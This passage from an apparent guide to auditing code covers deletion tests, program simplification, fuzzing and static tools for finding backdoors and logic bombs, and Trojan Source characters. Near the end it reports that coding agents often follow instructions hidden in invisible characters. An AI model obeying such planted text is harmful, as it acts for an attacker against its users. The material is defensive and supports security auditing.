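An auditor can also look for surplus code with a deletion test, which removes a piece of code and re-runs the tests to see whether anything changes. This finds some useless code that a backward walk keeps, such as a line behind an impossible condition. But it also removes latent code, because it shows only that the test results stayed the same.

### One line at a time

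Brameier follows the backward walk with a second method, Algorithm 3.2:

1. Score the program on the fitness cases.
2. Delete the first instruction.
3. Score the program again.
4. If the score is the same, leave the instruction out. Otherwise, put it back.
5. Delete the next instruction and go back to step 3. Stop at the end of the program.

Suppose the tests for the delivery-fee program cover a good range of weights but never use the code 730114.

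| Line | Code | Effect of deleting it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a = 2 * w | Wrong fee | Put back |
| 2 | b = a + 7 | None | Leave out |
| 3 | a = a + 1 | Fee 1 too low | Put back |
| 4 | a = a - 1 | Fee 1 too high | Put back |
| 5 | if w > 10 and w < 5: a = 99 | None | Leave out |
| 6 | if code == 730114: a = 0 | None in the tests | Leave out |
| 7 | return a | No fee | Put back |

The backward walk removed only line 2, so the deletion test does better on line 5. But the deletion test keeps the useless pair, lines 3 and 4, and removes line 6, which is latent.

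The client never asked for line 6, so the mistake does no harm here, but a line the client wanted could disappear the same way. The auditor should keep and read a list of the deleted lines, because the shortened program contains no evidence that someone once gave one customer code free delivery.

A single pass can also miss code that becomes useless only after a later deletion. Suppose a program contains these two lines, and variables start at 0:

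```
1  k = 1
2  a = a * k
```

Deleting line 1 makes a zero, so the method restores that line. It then deletes line 2, which only multiplies by 1. Nothing uses k anymore, but the method has already checked line 1, so removing that line would take a second pass.

Comparing total scores can also hide changes. If a deletion adds 2 to the error on one fitness case and subtracts 2 from the error on another, the total stays the same even though two answers have changed. Comparing the output on every case is safer.

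The method is slow. For a program with n instructions and m fitness cases, it scores the program about n times. Each scoring takes m runs of up to n instructions, so the total is on the order of m × n² executed instructions. For a program of 180 instructions and 400 fitness cases, the averages in one of Brameier's experiments, that is up to 13 million. Brameier considers this too much computation during evolution but worthwhile afterwards, for someone who wants to understand the finished program. In everyday software, the time depends on the test suite. If the suite takes ten minutes to run, testing a million lines one by one would take 19 years of computing time.

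To find groups like lines 3 and 4, Brameier suggests repeating the method for every pair of instructions, then every set of three, and so on. A program with 50 instructions has only 1,225 pairs, but the number of combinations of all sizes doubles with each extra instruction.

### Faster ways to simplify

Delta debugging saves time by trying to delete large blocks first. Andreas Zeller and Ralf Hildebrandt developed it to shrink inputs that made programs crash, but it also works on code. A simple version tries to delete each half of the program. If it can't delete either half, it tries smaller blocks, and eventually single lines. *Revisiting Code Debloating with Ground Truth-based Evaluation* (Bilal, Zaffar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chisel and Blade use this method. Both are debloating tools, which cut a program down to the features a particular user needs.

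On the delivery-fee program, the tool would first try deleting lines 1 to 3 and then lines 4 to 6, and both deletions would change the fee. It might then try four smaller blocks: line 1, line 2, lines 3 and 4, and lines 5 and 6. It can delete all of these except line 1, leaving only lines 1 and 7. The useless pair, lines 3 and 4, disappears because both lines happened to be in the same block. If line 5 stood between them, they would fall in different blocks and both would survive. When delta debugging finishes, deleting any single remaining line would change the test results, but it may still be possible to delete two lines together.

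Random deletion can find such pairs without relying on their position. In *Effective Simplification of Evolved Push Programs Using a Simple, Stochastic Hill-climber*, Spector and Helmuth (2014) used it on programs in Push, a language designed for genetic programming. Push has so few syntax rules that a program still runs after almost any deletion. In 80% of steps, their method removes one or two randomly chosen pieces, and in the rest it removes the parentheses inside a piece. It keeps the shorter program only if the score on every fitness case is unchanged.

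Each simplification ran for 10,000 steps. A program with 100 pieces has 4,950 pairs. If half of the removals take two pieces, the system tries about 4,000 pairs, which gives it a 55% chance of trying any particular pair at least once. The chance rises as the program shrinks. Different runs can produce programs of different sizes, so Spector and Helmuth simplified each program 100 times.

In *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming*, Banzhaf and Bakurov (2024) find redundant code by comparing values instead of guessing which pieces cancel out. Their programs are trees, and their system records the output of every subtree (a node and everything below it) on the training data. It then finds subtrees with matching outputs and replaces the largest with its smallest match. Written as a tree, lines 1, 3 and 4 of the delivery-fee program are (2 × w + 1) − 1. This always has the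 same output as the smaller subtree 2 × w, so the system would remove the useless + 1 and − 1 without searching through combinations. Matching subtrees can also be in different branches, as in one example where the system matches X + X + X with 3 × X elsewhere in the tree.

The exact version of this method requires outputs to match to five decimal places. It made programs two to three times shorter on average. The approximate version also accepts outputs that are close, and it made programs 10 to 20 times shorter.

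The larger reduction does not mean that 90% or more of the code was useless. At the 10% setting, for instance, the system treats the most similar tenth of all subtree pairs as equivalent, so it will find something to cut even in a program with no redundancy. Approximation improved the population's average score but made the best programs worse. In one run, the coarser settings reduced the best program to a single node.

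Simplification described as "exact" may still change a program's behaviour on untested inputs. Javed and colleagues define exact simplification as preserving a program's behaviour, but they include methods that delete every node that no fitness case reaches, and such a node may be latent. Banzhaf and Bakurov's exact version likewise preserves outputs only on the training data. If no weight in that data is above 1,000, a subtree that adds a surcharge above that weight gives the same outputs as a smaller one without it, so the simplification removes the surcharge. Replacing A × 0 with 0, where A is any whole number, is exact for every input.

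### Effects on new inputs

Simplified programs often do better on new inputs. Helmuth, McPhee and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Improving Generalization of Evolved Programs through Automatic Simplification*, using 899 evolved Push programs that passed all their training cases for 24 beginners' programming problems. They simplified each program 100 times with each of five random methods, then ran the results on unseen test cases.

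| Before simplification | Simplified versions that failed unseen cases | Simplified versions that passed them all |
|---|---|---|
| Failed unseen cases | 102,617 | 53,787 |
| Passed them all | 3,735 | 289,265 |

The share that passed rose from 65% to 76%. Removing functionless code could not have caused this, because it doesn't change the output on any input. The 57,522 simplifications that changed the outcome, 13% of the total, must have removed or disabled latent code. In these programs, such code was harmful far more often than useful.

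Programs that were still large after simplification were less likely to improve. Helmuth and colleagues suggest that large programs contain many pieces fitted to individual training cases. A deletion test can't remove such a piece if a training result depends on it.

Simplification broke only 1.3% of the versions made from programs that had passed, but this low average doesn't guarantee that deletion is safe for a particular program. On a problem called Double Letters, five of the six programs consistently worked after simplification. One of the five methods made 100 simplified versions of the sixth, and only 37 passed the unseen cases.

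*Stepping Stones to Inductive Synthesis of Low-Level Looping Programs* (Rosin, 2019) reports a smaller improvement. Its system searches for programs by making small random changes. Once a program passes every training case, the system favours versions with more blank instructions. Of the accepted programs that passed the training cases, 79.9% also passed every unseen case, averaged over 18 problems. Of the final, simplified programs, 84.3% did. The figure was 100% for runs that reached the smallest program size for their problem.

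This supports choosing the simplest program that passes, but it doesn't isolate the effect of deletion, because Rosin compared different programs from the same run and the search changed instructions as well as blanking them out.

Neither study shows that deleting code would improve software written by people or coding agents. Nobody wrote the surplus code in these programs for a purpose, but much of the latent code in ordinary software is there to handle rare inputs.

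### What an unchanged result proves

Ordinary software, too, often passes its tests after a random edit. In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues studied 22 programs, including the compression tool bzip2 and the search tool grep. They copied, deleted or swapped randomly chosen statements and low-level instructions, but only in code that the tests ran. On average, 36.8% of these edits were neutral, meaning the program still passed all its tests. The lowest rate for any program was 21.2%.

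The share of neutral edits includes copies and swaps as well as deletions, so it doesn't measure how much code an auditor could delete. Poor tests explain only some of the neutral edits. The average was 43.7% for the everyday programs, whose tests ran only 38% of the code, but it was still 26.7% for four small sorting programs whose tests ran every instruction.

Schulte and colleagues examined 35 neutral edits to one of the sorting programs by hand, and every edited version still sorted correctly. Twelve edits changed only the spacing of the output, ten changed internal values that made no difference, and six added surplus computation. At least 29 of the 35 affected the running program without changing anything its users had asked for.

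Other neutral edits changed behaviour that did matter. The researchers planted bugs in 11 programs and made 5,000 variants of each, checking that they were neutral without using the test that would reveal the bug. In eight of the programs, at least one variant passed that test, so an edit had fixed the bug without affecting the existing tests. A similar edit could just as well introduce a bug that those tests miss.

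An error can also disappear before it reaches the output. Langdon (2022), in *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming*, evolved ten tree-shaped programs to produce the Fibonacci numbers. Eight of the trees had more than 23,000 nodes. Langdon replaced the value at one node with a random number while the program was running, and repeated this for every node on each of 20 fitness cases. Of the 9.7 million changes, 99.7% left the output unchanged. Adding 1 to the value instead gave similar results.

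Langdon calls this failed disruption propagation. Most calculations lose information. A result of 8 could come from 3 + 5 or 2 + 6, and multiplying by 0 gives 0 whatever the other number is. An error therefore has a chance of disappearing at each step. In these trees, 14 to 23 nested functions were enough to cut the number of surviving errors by a factor of 100. The 99.7% figure comes from programs that had bloated for 1,000 generations, so it is a poor guide to ordinary software, but errors can disappear there too.

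For example, suppose the delivery company rounds each fee up to a multiple of 10. Deleting line 4 makes the unrounded fee 1 too high. At a weight of 3, the fee changes from 6 to 7, and both round up to 10. At a weight of 5, it changes from 10 to 11, which rounds up to 20, so the customer pays 20 instead of 10. Line 4 would look useless until a test used a weight that was a multiple of 5, but a test that checked the fee before rounding would show the line's effect at any weight.

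Langdon (2024) reports that deeply nested code in C and C++ programs tends to withstand more changes, and recommends placing many checks close together throughout a system. For the same reason, a deletion test reveals more when it includes tests of individual functions as well as tests of the whole program.

Sometimes the effect does reach the output, but no test checks it. *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods* (2018) describes a quick way to find such cases, based on a proposal by Niedermayr and colleagues. The procedure removes the whole body of a method (a function that belongs to an object or class) and runs the tests. If the method must return a value, the procedure instead tries several versions, each returning a fixed value such as 0 or 1. A method is pseudo-tested if the tests run it but still pass with every version.

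*Descartes* (2018) presents a tool that does this for Java programs. The tool creates only a few versions of each method, so it needs far fewer test runs than deleting single instructions would. *Extreme mutation testing in practice* (2021) cites an earlier study of 19 open-source projects, in which the median share of pseudo-tested methods was 10.1%.

A pseudo-tested method may be neither functionless nor latent. Suppose a method saves a receipt for every order, but the tests check only the fee. If the auditor deletes the method's body, the program stops saving receipts even on the inputs that the tests use, yet every test passes. Testing more weights and customer codes won't reveal the loss. The auditor has to add a check that the receipt exists. A coverage report won't show that this check is missing, because the tests do run the method.

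### Deletions that went wrong

Automatic repair systems have accepted code deletions as bug fixes. These systems start with a program that fails at least one test and try edits until every test passes. In 2015, Zichao Qi and colleagues at MIT re-examined the published patches from three systems. One of them, GenProg, had reportedly fixed 55 of 105 bugs, but Qi's team found correct patches for only two.

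Most of the patches only removed functionality. Removing a feature that gives a wrong answer can be enough to make the failing test pass. Some patches removed features that users needed or introduced security flaws. Weak tests made this easier, since some checked only that the program finished without reporting an error. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. It produced at least as many correct patches as any of the three systems, which shows that their more elaborate edits had achieved little.

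Debloating tools deliberately remove working features, so they need a way to determine which code to keep. *A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools* (Brown, Meily and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes code that no intended use requires from code that only some users can do without, such as support for an obsolete image format. The researchers tried ten tools on 20 programs. On programs of medium and high complexity, only 22% of attempts produced a usable version. They also ran generated inputs through the original and debloated programs to look for differences. By this stricter standard, only 13% of all attempts produced a sound and robust program.

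Bilal and colleagues measured the tools' mistakes more directly. They chose one task for each of 11 programs, such as creating a directory with given permissions. Two researchers separately cut each program by hand to the code its task needed, including error handling. Their versions agreed closely. For the directory program, the correct version had 2,967 of the original 5,673 lines.

In the worst case, tools that relied on test runs removed 94% of the code that should have stayed, which shows how much necessary code a set of tests can leave unprotected. Tools that analysed the program without running it often kept code from every function that should have been removed.

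The test-based tools often removed error handling, because tests rarely trigger the errors it handles. They also removed locks, which stop parallel parts of a program from using the same data at the same time. Without a lock, a delivery system could sell the last place on a van twice, but only if two orders arrived at almost the same moment. Because the failure depends on timing, the program could pass the same test many times and still fail in use.

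### Parts that matter without a visible connection

A deletion test can also show that a component is necessary when the layout suggests otherwise. In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell a low tone from a high one. The circuit could use 100 cells. Thompson tested which ones mattered by holding their outputs constant, and most made no difference. But the circuit worked less well without a few cells that had no connected path to the output.

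Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling. Evolution had selected circuits by how they behaved on a real chip, so the circuits could use physical effects that a wiring diagram leaves out. Someone tracing the diagram backward would have classed the cells as functionless.

Helmuth and colleagues note that some evolved Push programs use the number of instructions waiting to run as a constant, without ever running those instructions. Deleting one of them changes the number, but replacing it with a blank instruction doesn't. An auditor can try both to find out whether the program needs what an instruction does or only its presence.

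### When to delete, when to add a test and when to stop

An auditor should delete code only with a reason beyond an unchanged test result. The best reason is an argument that covers every possible input. Such an argument justifies deleting line 2, line 5, and lines 3 and 4 as a pair.

Working code can also be deleted if the client confirms that nobody wants it. Line 6 is an example, but the auditor should report it first, because whoever added it may have added something similar elsewhere.

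If the auditor can think of an input on which the code should affect the result, they add a test with that input and run it before and after deleting the code. With a weight of 3 and the code 730114, the fee is 0 with line 6 and 6 without it, so line 6 affects the fee, and the client can decide whether it should.

If a new test gives the same result with and without the deleted code, the auditor has learned about only one more input. Running generated inputs through the original and shortened programs covers many more, but is less likely to expose latent code when the trigger is rare. Error handling, security checks and locks should stay unless the auditor can justify removing them without relying on tests.

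Once a complete pass of single-line deletions removes nothing, it is worth trying pairs of lines that change the same variable, as lines 3 and 4 do, but rarely worth trying every combination. Some code will remain that the auditor can neither prove useless nor connect to any input. It should stay in the program, with a note that its purpose is unknown, because a wrong deletion can do far more harm than a little extra reading.

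## Finding code that acts only on rare inputs

Ordinary tests almost never expose code that acts only on rare inputs. For each branch the tests have not run, an auditor needs either an input that reaches it or a proof that no such input exists. A constraint solver can often provide one or the other for small programs. For larger programs, the available methods mostly improve the odds of triggering such code or flag suspicious sections, many of which turn out to be harmless.

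### How many tests a rare trigger takes

If each random test has probability p of hitting the trigger, the chance that n tests all miss it is (1 − p)^n. Therefore:

```
chance of at least one hit = 1 - (1 - p)^n
tests for a 95% chance     = ln(0.05) / ln(1 - p), or about 3 / p
```

In the delivery-fee program, line 6 waives the fee for one of the million possible six-digit codes. A suite of 1,000 random tests has about a 0.1% chance of trying that code. A million random tests miss it 37% of the time, because some codes repeat and others never come up. Reaching a 95% chance of trying it takes about 3 million random tests. Testing every code once is certain to find it and takes only a million tests, but a twelve-digit code would require a trillion.

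By the same formula, if n random tests turn up no failure, an auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. This holds only for inputs chosen the same way as the test inputs. If the tests use existing customers' codes and none of those is 730114, no number of tests will trigger line 6, but someone who knows that code can trigger it every time.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had coding agents write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, using the specification from a 1986 experiment with human programmers. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed 200 random tests, but 21 of those 48 gave at least one wrong answer on a million further random inputs.

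The worst version failed on 10,469 inputs, about 1% of them, and a version with that failure rate has a 12% chance of passing 200 tests. Most of the others failed on a few hundred. A version that fails on 400 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 tests, so the first round of testing was unlikely to catch one like that.

### From a coverage report to an input

A branch coverage report can at least show an auditor where to look. If the tests never use 730114, it lists the assignments in lines 5 and 6 as never run. A line coverage report may mark both lines as covered, because the program checks their conditions on every run. Neither report shows which assignment can never run and which runs only on a rare input.

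Even improved tests can leave some code unexecuted. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, built test suites for 224 programming problems and refined some by hand. The suites covered only 94.8% of branches on average in the human-written reference solutions. Some of the remaining code was unreachable with valid inputs or irrelevant to the specification.

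Symbolic execution can tell the two lines apart. It runs a program on symbols instead of particular numbers and records the conditions that lead to each branch. After line 1 of the delivery-fee program, a is 2w. After line 3 it is 2w + 1, and after line 4 it is 2w again, which shows that lines 3 and 4 cancel out. Lines 5 and 6 each split the run in two, giving four paths. A constraint solver then looks for values that satisfy all the conditions on a path.

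| Condition on line 5 | Condition on line 6 | Solver's result | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | Impossible | |
| True | False | Impossible | |
| False | True | Possible, with code 730114 | 0 |
| False | False | Possible, with any other code | 2w |

The solver proves that line 5 never assigns anything, and it returns an input that triggers line 6. It doesn't find this input by chance, so a twelve-digit code would be no harder to find.

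Code that acts only on rare inputs is hard to find because the number of paths through a program can double with every branch. Thirty independent branches give about a billion paths, and loops can add many more. Searching only for inputs that reach a particular place in the code can reduce the work. *ROSA* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool called Firmalice that does this. An analyst marks an operation that only logged-in users should be able to perform, and the tool takes a backward slice from that point and uses symbolic execution to find inputs that reach it. An input that gets there without a valid login suggests a backdoor, a hidden way to gain access or privileges. But the analyst has to find the operation first, which can require reverse-engineering compiled code.

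Solvers also struggle with calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse, as in cryptography. For example, triggering the backdoor in xz, a widely used compression tool, required a secret key that only the attacker held, so Kokkonis and colleagues left it out of their tests. When a solver gives up on a branch, the auditor still doesn't know whether the branch is reachable and has to read it.

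### Fuzzing for hidden behaviour

Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. A coverage-guided fuzzer starts with a few sample inputs and makes small random changes to them. Whenever a changed input reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it and changes it further. This lets it satisfy a series of conditions one at a time, whereas a purely random input would have to satisfy them all at once.

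This feedback does not help with a single exact comparison like the one in line 6, because a customer code with five correct digits reaches no more of the program than one with none. Modern fuzzers such as AFL++ can split a long comparison into short ones, so that each correct part counts as progress. Splitting by digit would leave at most ten values to try for each of six digits, or 60 instead of a million. AFL++ can also change parts of the input to match the values that the program compares them with.

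The fuzzer also has to recognise when it has found something. Fuzzers usually look for crashes, but a well-made backdoor works without crashing. Kokkonis and colleagues built ROSA, a tool based on AFL++, to look for unexplained differences in behaviour instead:

1. Fuzz the program for one minute and keep inputs that take different routes through the code, as examples of normal behaviour.
2. Fuzz it for much longer. For each new input, find the stored example whose route is most similar.
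3. Compare the kinds of system call that the two inputs cause. A system call is a request to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program.
4. If they differ, report both inputs for a person to check.

Suppose someone has added a secret password to a program that runs commands for authorised users. Wrong passwords normally produce an error message, but the secret one makes the program run a command. ROSA can detect that difference without any information about the program's purpose.

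The researchers tested ROSA on 17 backdoors, seven real and ten planted for the study by a colleague who had not worked on the tool. They also tried Stringer, an older tool that looks for suspicious fixed text in a program without running it.

| | ROSA | Stringer |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors found | 17 of 17 | 4 of 17 |
| Time to find one | About 1.5 hours on average, on 8 processor cores | 4 seconds to 6 minutes |
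| Average number of items to check by hand | 7 inputs | 308 pieces of text |

Checking an input took an expert about two minutes, or roughly 15 minutes for a typical program. ROSA found the backdoor in 156 of 180 eight-hour runs by recognising the change in behaviour when the fuzzer hit the trigger. In the other 24 runs, the fuzzer never hit it.

Ten runs with standard starting inputs all missed a backdoor in the web server of a Belkin router, but seven of ten found it when the starting inputs targeted the part of the server that reads web addresses. In the runs with standard inputs, an expert would have had to dismiss about four wrongly flagged inputs per run, which gives a rough idea of how many false alarms to expect when no trigger turns up.

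ROSA would miss line 6 even if the fuzzer tried 730114, because the line changes only the fee, and a program makes the same system calls to display a 0 as to display a 6. An auditor can catch the line with the rule, taken from the client's request, that two orders of the same weight must cost the same. The fuzzer then changes only the customer code and reports any change in the fee. The auditor doesn't need a list of correct fees but does have to think of the rule.

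*SAFuzz* (Yang, Inani and colleagues, 2026) applied fuzzing to AI-written code. The system uses a language model to write the fuzzing set-up for each program and to help estimate which programs are risky, then fuzzes only those. On 1,152 solutions to 96 programming problems, 85.7% of the programs it marked as risky had bugs, compared with 77.9% for an earlier system. The earlier system also spent 1.71 times as long fuzzing. Combining *SAFuzz* with automatically written unit tests raised the share of bugs found from 67.3% to 79.5%.

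The 85.7% figure would probably be lower on ordinary code. Half of the prompts steered the model towards a flaw, and about 58% of the programs had bugs, so marking every program as risky would have been right about 58% of the time. SAFuzz looks for crashes, timeouts, number overflows and inconsistent results. Line 6 causes none of these, so it would not be reported. SAFuzz might also skip the program altogether because it is so short and simple.

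A fuzzing campaign has no natural end, and each new bug tends to take much more computing to find than the last. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) describes statistical methods for estimating the risk of stopping. A simple way to estimate the chance that the next input takes a new path is to divide the number of paths seen exactly once by the number of inputs tried. Many one-off paths suggest that others remain undiscovered. But if 1,000 tests of the delivery-fee program all take the same path, no path has appeared exactly once, so the estimate is zero even though line 6 has yet to run. The 3/n rule is safer here because it gives an upper limit of 0.3%.

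### Searching for suspicious conditions

Some tools try to recognise a trigger from the code itself, without needing an input that sets it off. TriggerScope looks for logic bombs in Android apps, meaning malicious code that runs only under particular conditions. Samhi and Bartel (2021) explain how it works in *On The (In)Effectiveness of Static Logic Bomb Detection for Android Apps*. The tool uses symbolic execution to track values related to time, location and text messages. It then looks for conditions that compare such a value with one fixed in the code, and reports a condition if the code behind it calls a sensitive function, such as one that reads the phone's identity number.

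TriggerScope's developers reported that the tool wrongly flagged 0.3% of harmless apps. They could not share it, so Samhi and Bartel built their own version from the published description and ran it on 508,122 apps. Their version finished analyzing 79.9% of them, taking 21 seconds each on average, and flagged 99,651. At least 17% of the apps it analyzed were false positives, judging by whether any antivirus program also flagged them.

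In a separate sample of 11,338 apps chosen because they appeared harmless, this version of the tool flagged 3,099. Samhi and Bartel report this as 27% of the whole sample, but the tool finished analysing only 7,297 apps, so it flagged 42% of those.

Most false alarms came from conditions involving time, which made up 98% of the triggers reported in the large study. Harmless apps check the time constantly, and some also react to specific messages. For example, one app makes a student's phone vibrate during an exam when a friend sends the right text. This condition looks just like one that waits for an attacker's command, and only the app's purpose shows that it belongs there.

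Samhi and Bartel could lower the tool's false-positive rate to about 0.3%, but only by making it miss more. With its full list of sensitive functions, the tool missed 45.7% of a set of malicious apps. To reach the lower rate by cutting functions from the list at random, they had to remove over 90% of them, and the tool then missed between 70% and 95% of the apps. Another way to lower the rate was to analyse only code in the app's own package, which in some apps meant ignoring more than 93% of the code.

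In *Difuzer* (2021), researchers checked TriggerScope's reports by hand and found that 35 of 37 (94.6%) were false alarms. This is a share of alarms, while Samhi and Bartel's 17% for the same approach is a share of apps. Both figures can be true when real logic bombs are rare. Suppose 100 apps in 100,000 contain one, and a tool finds 54 of them but also flags 17% of the other apps. An auditor would get about 17,000 false alarms along with the 54 real ones.

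Difuzer, a newer tool that looks for unusual conditions of any kind, did better. Of its 102 reports, 72 were false alarms and 30 were logic bombs, including both that TriggerScope found.

These tools are more useful for showing a reader where to look than for deciding whether an app is safe. Samhi and Bartel examined 200 apps by hand, and when a report was correct, it led them to the malicious code in under two minutes on average. But a clean result is weak evidence that an app is safe. Analysis time grew exponentially with the number of branches, so the tool could not finish analyzing many complicated apps. TriggerScope would also ignore line 6, because a customer code is not a time, a place or a text message.

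### Measuring how rarely a condition matters

Hardware auditors can use rarity itself as the warning sign. Chip designers often buy parts of a design from other companies, and a hidden circuit in one of them could undermine the whole chip. A tool called FANCI looks for wires that almost never affect the wires they feed into. It calculates a control value, the share of cases in which flipping one input would change the output with the other inputs held fixed.

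If a circuit has three inputs and its output is on only when all three are on, flipping the first input changes the output only when the other two are on. That is one case in four, so the first input's control value is 1/4. A circuit that checks for the customer code 730114 needs 20 inputs, since 20 binary digits can represent any six-digit number. Flipping one of them changes the output only when the other 19 all match the code, so each input has a control value of 1/2^19, or about one in 524,000.

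FANCI can flag the code check without hitting the trigger. It estimates control values from a sample of cases, and nearly every sample gives zero for the code check, which is low enough to be suspicious. Line 5 would also score zero because its condition is never true, so the measure flags both lines but doesn't show which one is latent. It would also flag a legitimate password check, because almost every possible password is wrong.

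In *A Red Team/Blue Team Assessment of Functional Analysis Methods*, Waksman, Rajendran and colleagues (2014) tested FANCI in a contest. Teams submitted chip designs, each with one backdoor that they tried to get past the tool. The defenders caught every rarely active backdoor, with about an hour of manual analysis per design. They caught only a few of the frequently active backdoors, because these have much more influence on the circuit's behaviour.

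That weakness is less serious because ordinary testing has a good chance of exposing anything that acts often. Waksman and colleagues recommend combining the analysis with such testing. The analysis's running time grew roughly in proportion to the size of the design, but the largest designs would have taken longer than the three days available, so the team analysed only parts of them.

The same measure could in principle rank the branches of a program, but it would work badly on bloated programs. In Langdon's evolved trees, for example, so few internal changes affected the output that a low score would hardly distinguish a hidden trigger from functionless code.

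### Comparing independently written versions

An auditor who does not know what a program should output can compare it with other versions. The auditor asks several AI models to write the program from the same request, runs all the versions on the same inputs, and investigates every difference in output. Engineers have long used a related technique, N-version programming, in which several versions run side by side and the system uses the majority answer.

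An auditor with two versions of a program can use a solver to find an input on which they differ. If a second delivery-fee program lacked line 6, it would give the same fees as the first for every code except 730114, and the solver would return that code with some nonzero weight. Comparing the two versions on random inputs would still take about 3 million tries to find the difference.

The method fails when all the versions make the same mistake. If one program fails 4 of 20 tests and another fails 5, and their failures are independent, they should share 4 × 5 / 20 = 1 failure on average. Nogueira and colleagues compared programs written by twelve models against this baseline and found that 65.9% of pairs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the figure was 71.8%.

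Part of this overlap may arise because some tests are harder than others, and two programmers can fail a hard test for different reasons. But when the researchers read the faulty programs, they often found the same underlying fault even where the patterns of failure differed. A majority vote among five versions raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given. When all five versions came from the same model, the figure was only 24%.

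Ron and colleagues found the same problem in more recent models. At least two of the 48 interceptor programs failed on each of 429 inputs, compared with about 115 inputs expected by chance. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three. When the points lie nearly in a line, that circle can be far larger than the smallest one that contains them. Versions written by different agents in different programming languages made this mistake, so comparing them with each other would not have revealed it.

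Across all possible groups of three versions, voting still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. Much of that reduction came from outvoting one very poor version, which accounted for more than half of all the failures. At the 95th percentile, the number barely changed, from 429 to 419, because two versions with a shared fault outvote a correct one.

Comparison may work better against planted functions than against misunderstandings, though neither study tested this. Two models can easily misread the same sentence in a specification, but they are unlikely to invent the same free-delivery code. Comparison would still fail if all the versions shared a source of contamination, such as a project file with planted instructions, so the auditor should use models from different developers and give them only the request.

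### Watching what the program touches

A sandbox is a closed environment in which an auditor can run a program and record the files it opens, the network connections it makes and the permissions it requests. The delivery-fee program needs none of these, so any that appeared in the record would be suspicious. A sandbox could expose the hidden email in MITRE's card-payment example on the first payment, and the credential theft in the agent-framework case as soon as Python started, if the malicious code behaved the same way in the sandbox as outside it.

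For larger programs, the auditor needs a profile of normal behaviour. Kokkonis and colleagues describe HumIDIFy, a tool that identifies the kind of service a program provides and compares its features with what experts expect of that service. A web server, for example, may read and write files but should not use certain types of network connection. The tool can't detect a secret password, because logging someone in is normal behaviour for a server. It would also miss line 6, because calculating a fee of 0 doesn't interact with anything outside the program.

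Monitoring covers only what happens during the run, so it will miss code triggered by a date next year or by a condition that does not arise in the sandbox. It therefore works best with a method that supplies unusual inputs, as in ROSA. The same rules can also stay in force after the audit. If the operating system blocks the fee calculator from connecting to the network, latent code that tries to send data out will fail even if nobody has found it.

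### Characters that a reader cannot see

Source code can look different on screen from what the computer runs. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) summarises Trojan Source, an attack that Boucher and Anderson described. The attack uses characters that support right-to-left languages by changing the order in which text appears. Most compilers accept these characters inside comments and quoted text, so a reader may see instructions in one order while the compiler processes them in another. The same trick can make a person approve a command that differs from the one displayed.

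*What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024), a study of how well GPT models understand altered code, lists four groups of characters that a scan should cover:

- characters that reorder text
- characters that display as nothing
- characters that delete their neighbours on screen
- letters from different alphabets that look the same

A person can't do this scan by eye. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file, and 130 had no visible effect. The researchers warn that other programs may display some of these characters, so a file that looks clean in one editor may not in another.

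Software should check the stored characters themselves. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends comparing the raw file with a cleaned-up copy and raising an alert wherever the clean-up removed a control or formatting character. Code viewers should show such characters as visible codes. Look-alike letters need a separate check because they are ordinary letters. The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard list of characters, publishes tables of commonly confused characters.

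This kind of scan is quick and finds every character on its list without needing the input that triggers the code. It also flags harmless uses, such as Arabic or Hebrew text in a program's messages, which someone has to review. It does not flag line 6, which is written in plain characters.

The scan should cover the files that a coding agent reads as well as the code it writes. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) tested whether five language models would follow instructions written in invisible characters, across 8,308 outputs. Giving the models tools increased how often they obeyed these instructions by orders of magnitude, and coding agents always have tools. The encoding that worked depended on the company that made the model, so a scan that covers only the characters known to affect one model may leave another exposed.

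## How well human and AI reviewers find such code

Both human and AI reviewers miss many faults that researchers know are there. The best AI models of 2026 found about three quarters of the security flaws in one large test, and when they missed one, they usually reported a different problem in the same file. Researchers have much less evidence on how well reviewers of either kind recognise unneeded code. Coding agents now produce more code than people have time to read.

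To measure what share of faults a reviewer finds, researchers need to know beforehand which faults the code contains. They can plant faults themselves or use old code changes whose faults were discovered later.

### People looking for bugs

In 2007 Ka-Ping Yee planted bugs in Pvote, Yee's own voting-machine program of about 460 lines of Python, and asked reviewers to look for them. The blog Financial Cryptography (2013) describes this as part of a study by Yee and David Wagner of whether good coders can find security bugs. In December 2013 Wagner reconstructed a version of the code with a deliberately inserted bug, posted it as a public challenge, and asked people to report finds by private email so that others could keep looking.

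Pvote is short enough to read in an afternoon, so reviewers can't blame a missed bug on the amount of code. But unlike an ordinary reviewer, anyone who takes up such a challenge knows there is something to find. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), an online experiment with 150 participants, tested the effect of asking reviewers to focus on security. This instruction raised their chance of finding a vulnerability about eightfold, by the researchers' estimate. Adding a security checklist made no significant further difference, even when the checklist was tailored to the change.

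Reviewers who look for security problems still miss some. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013) had 30 developers review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven. More experienced developers were not necessarily better reviewers, and developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones.

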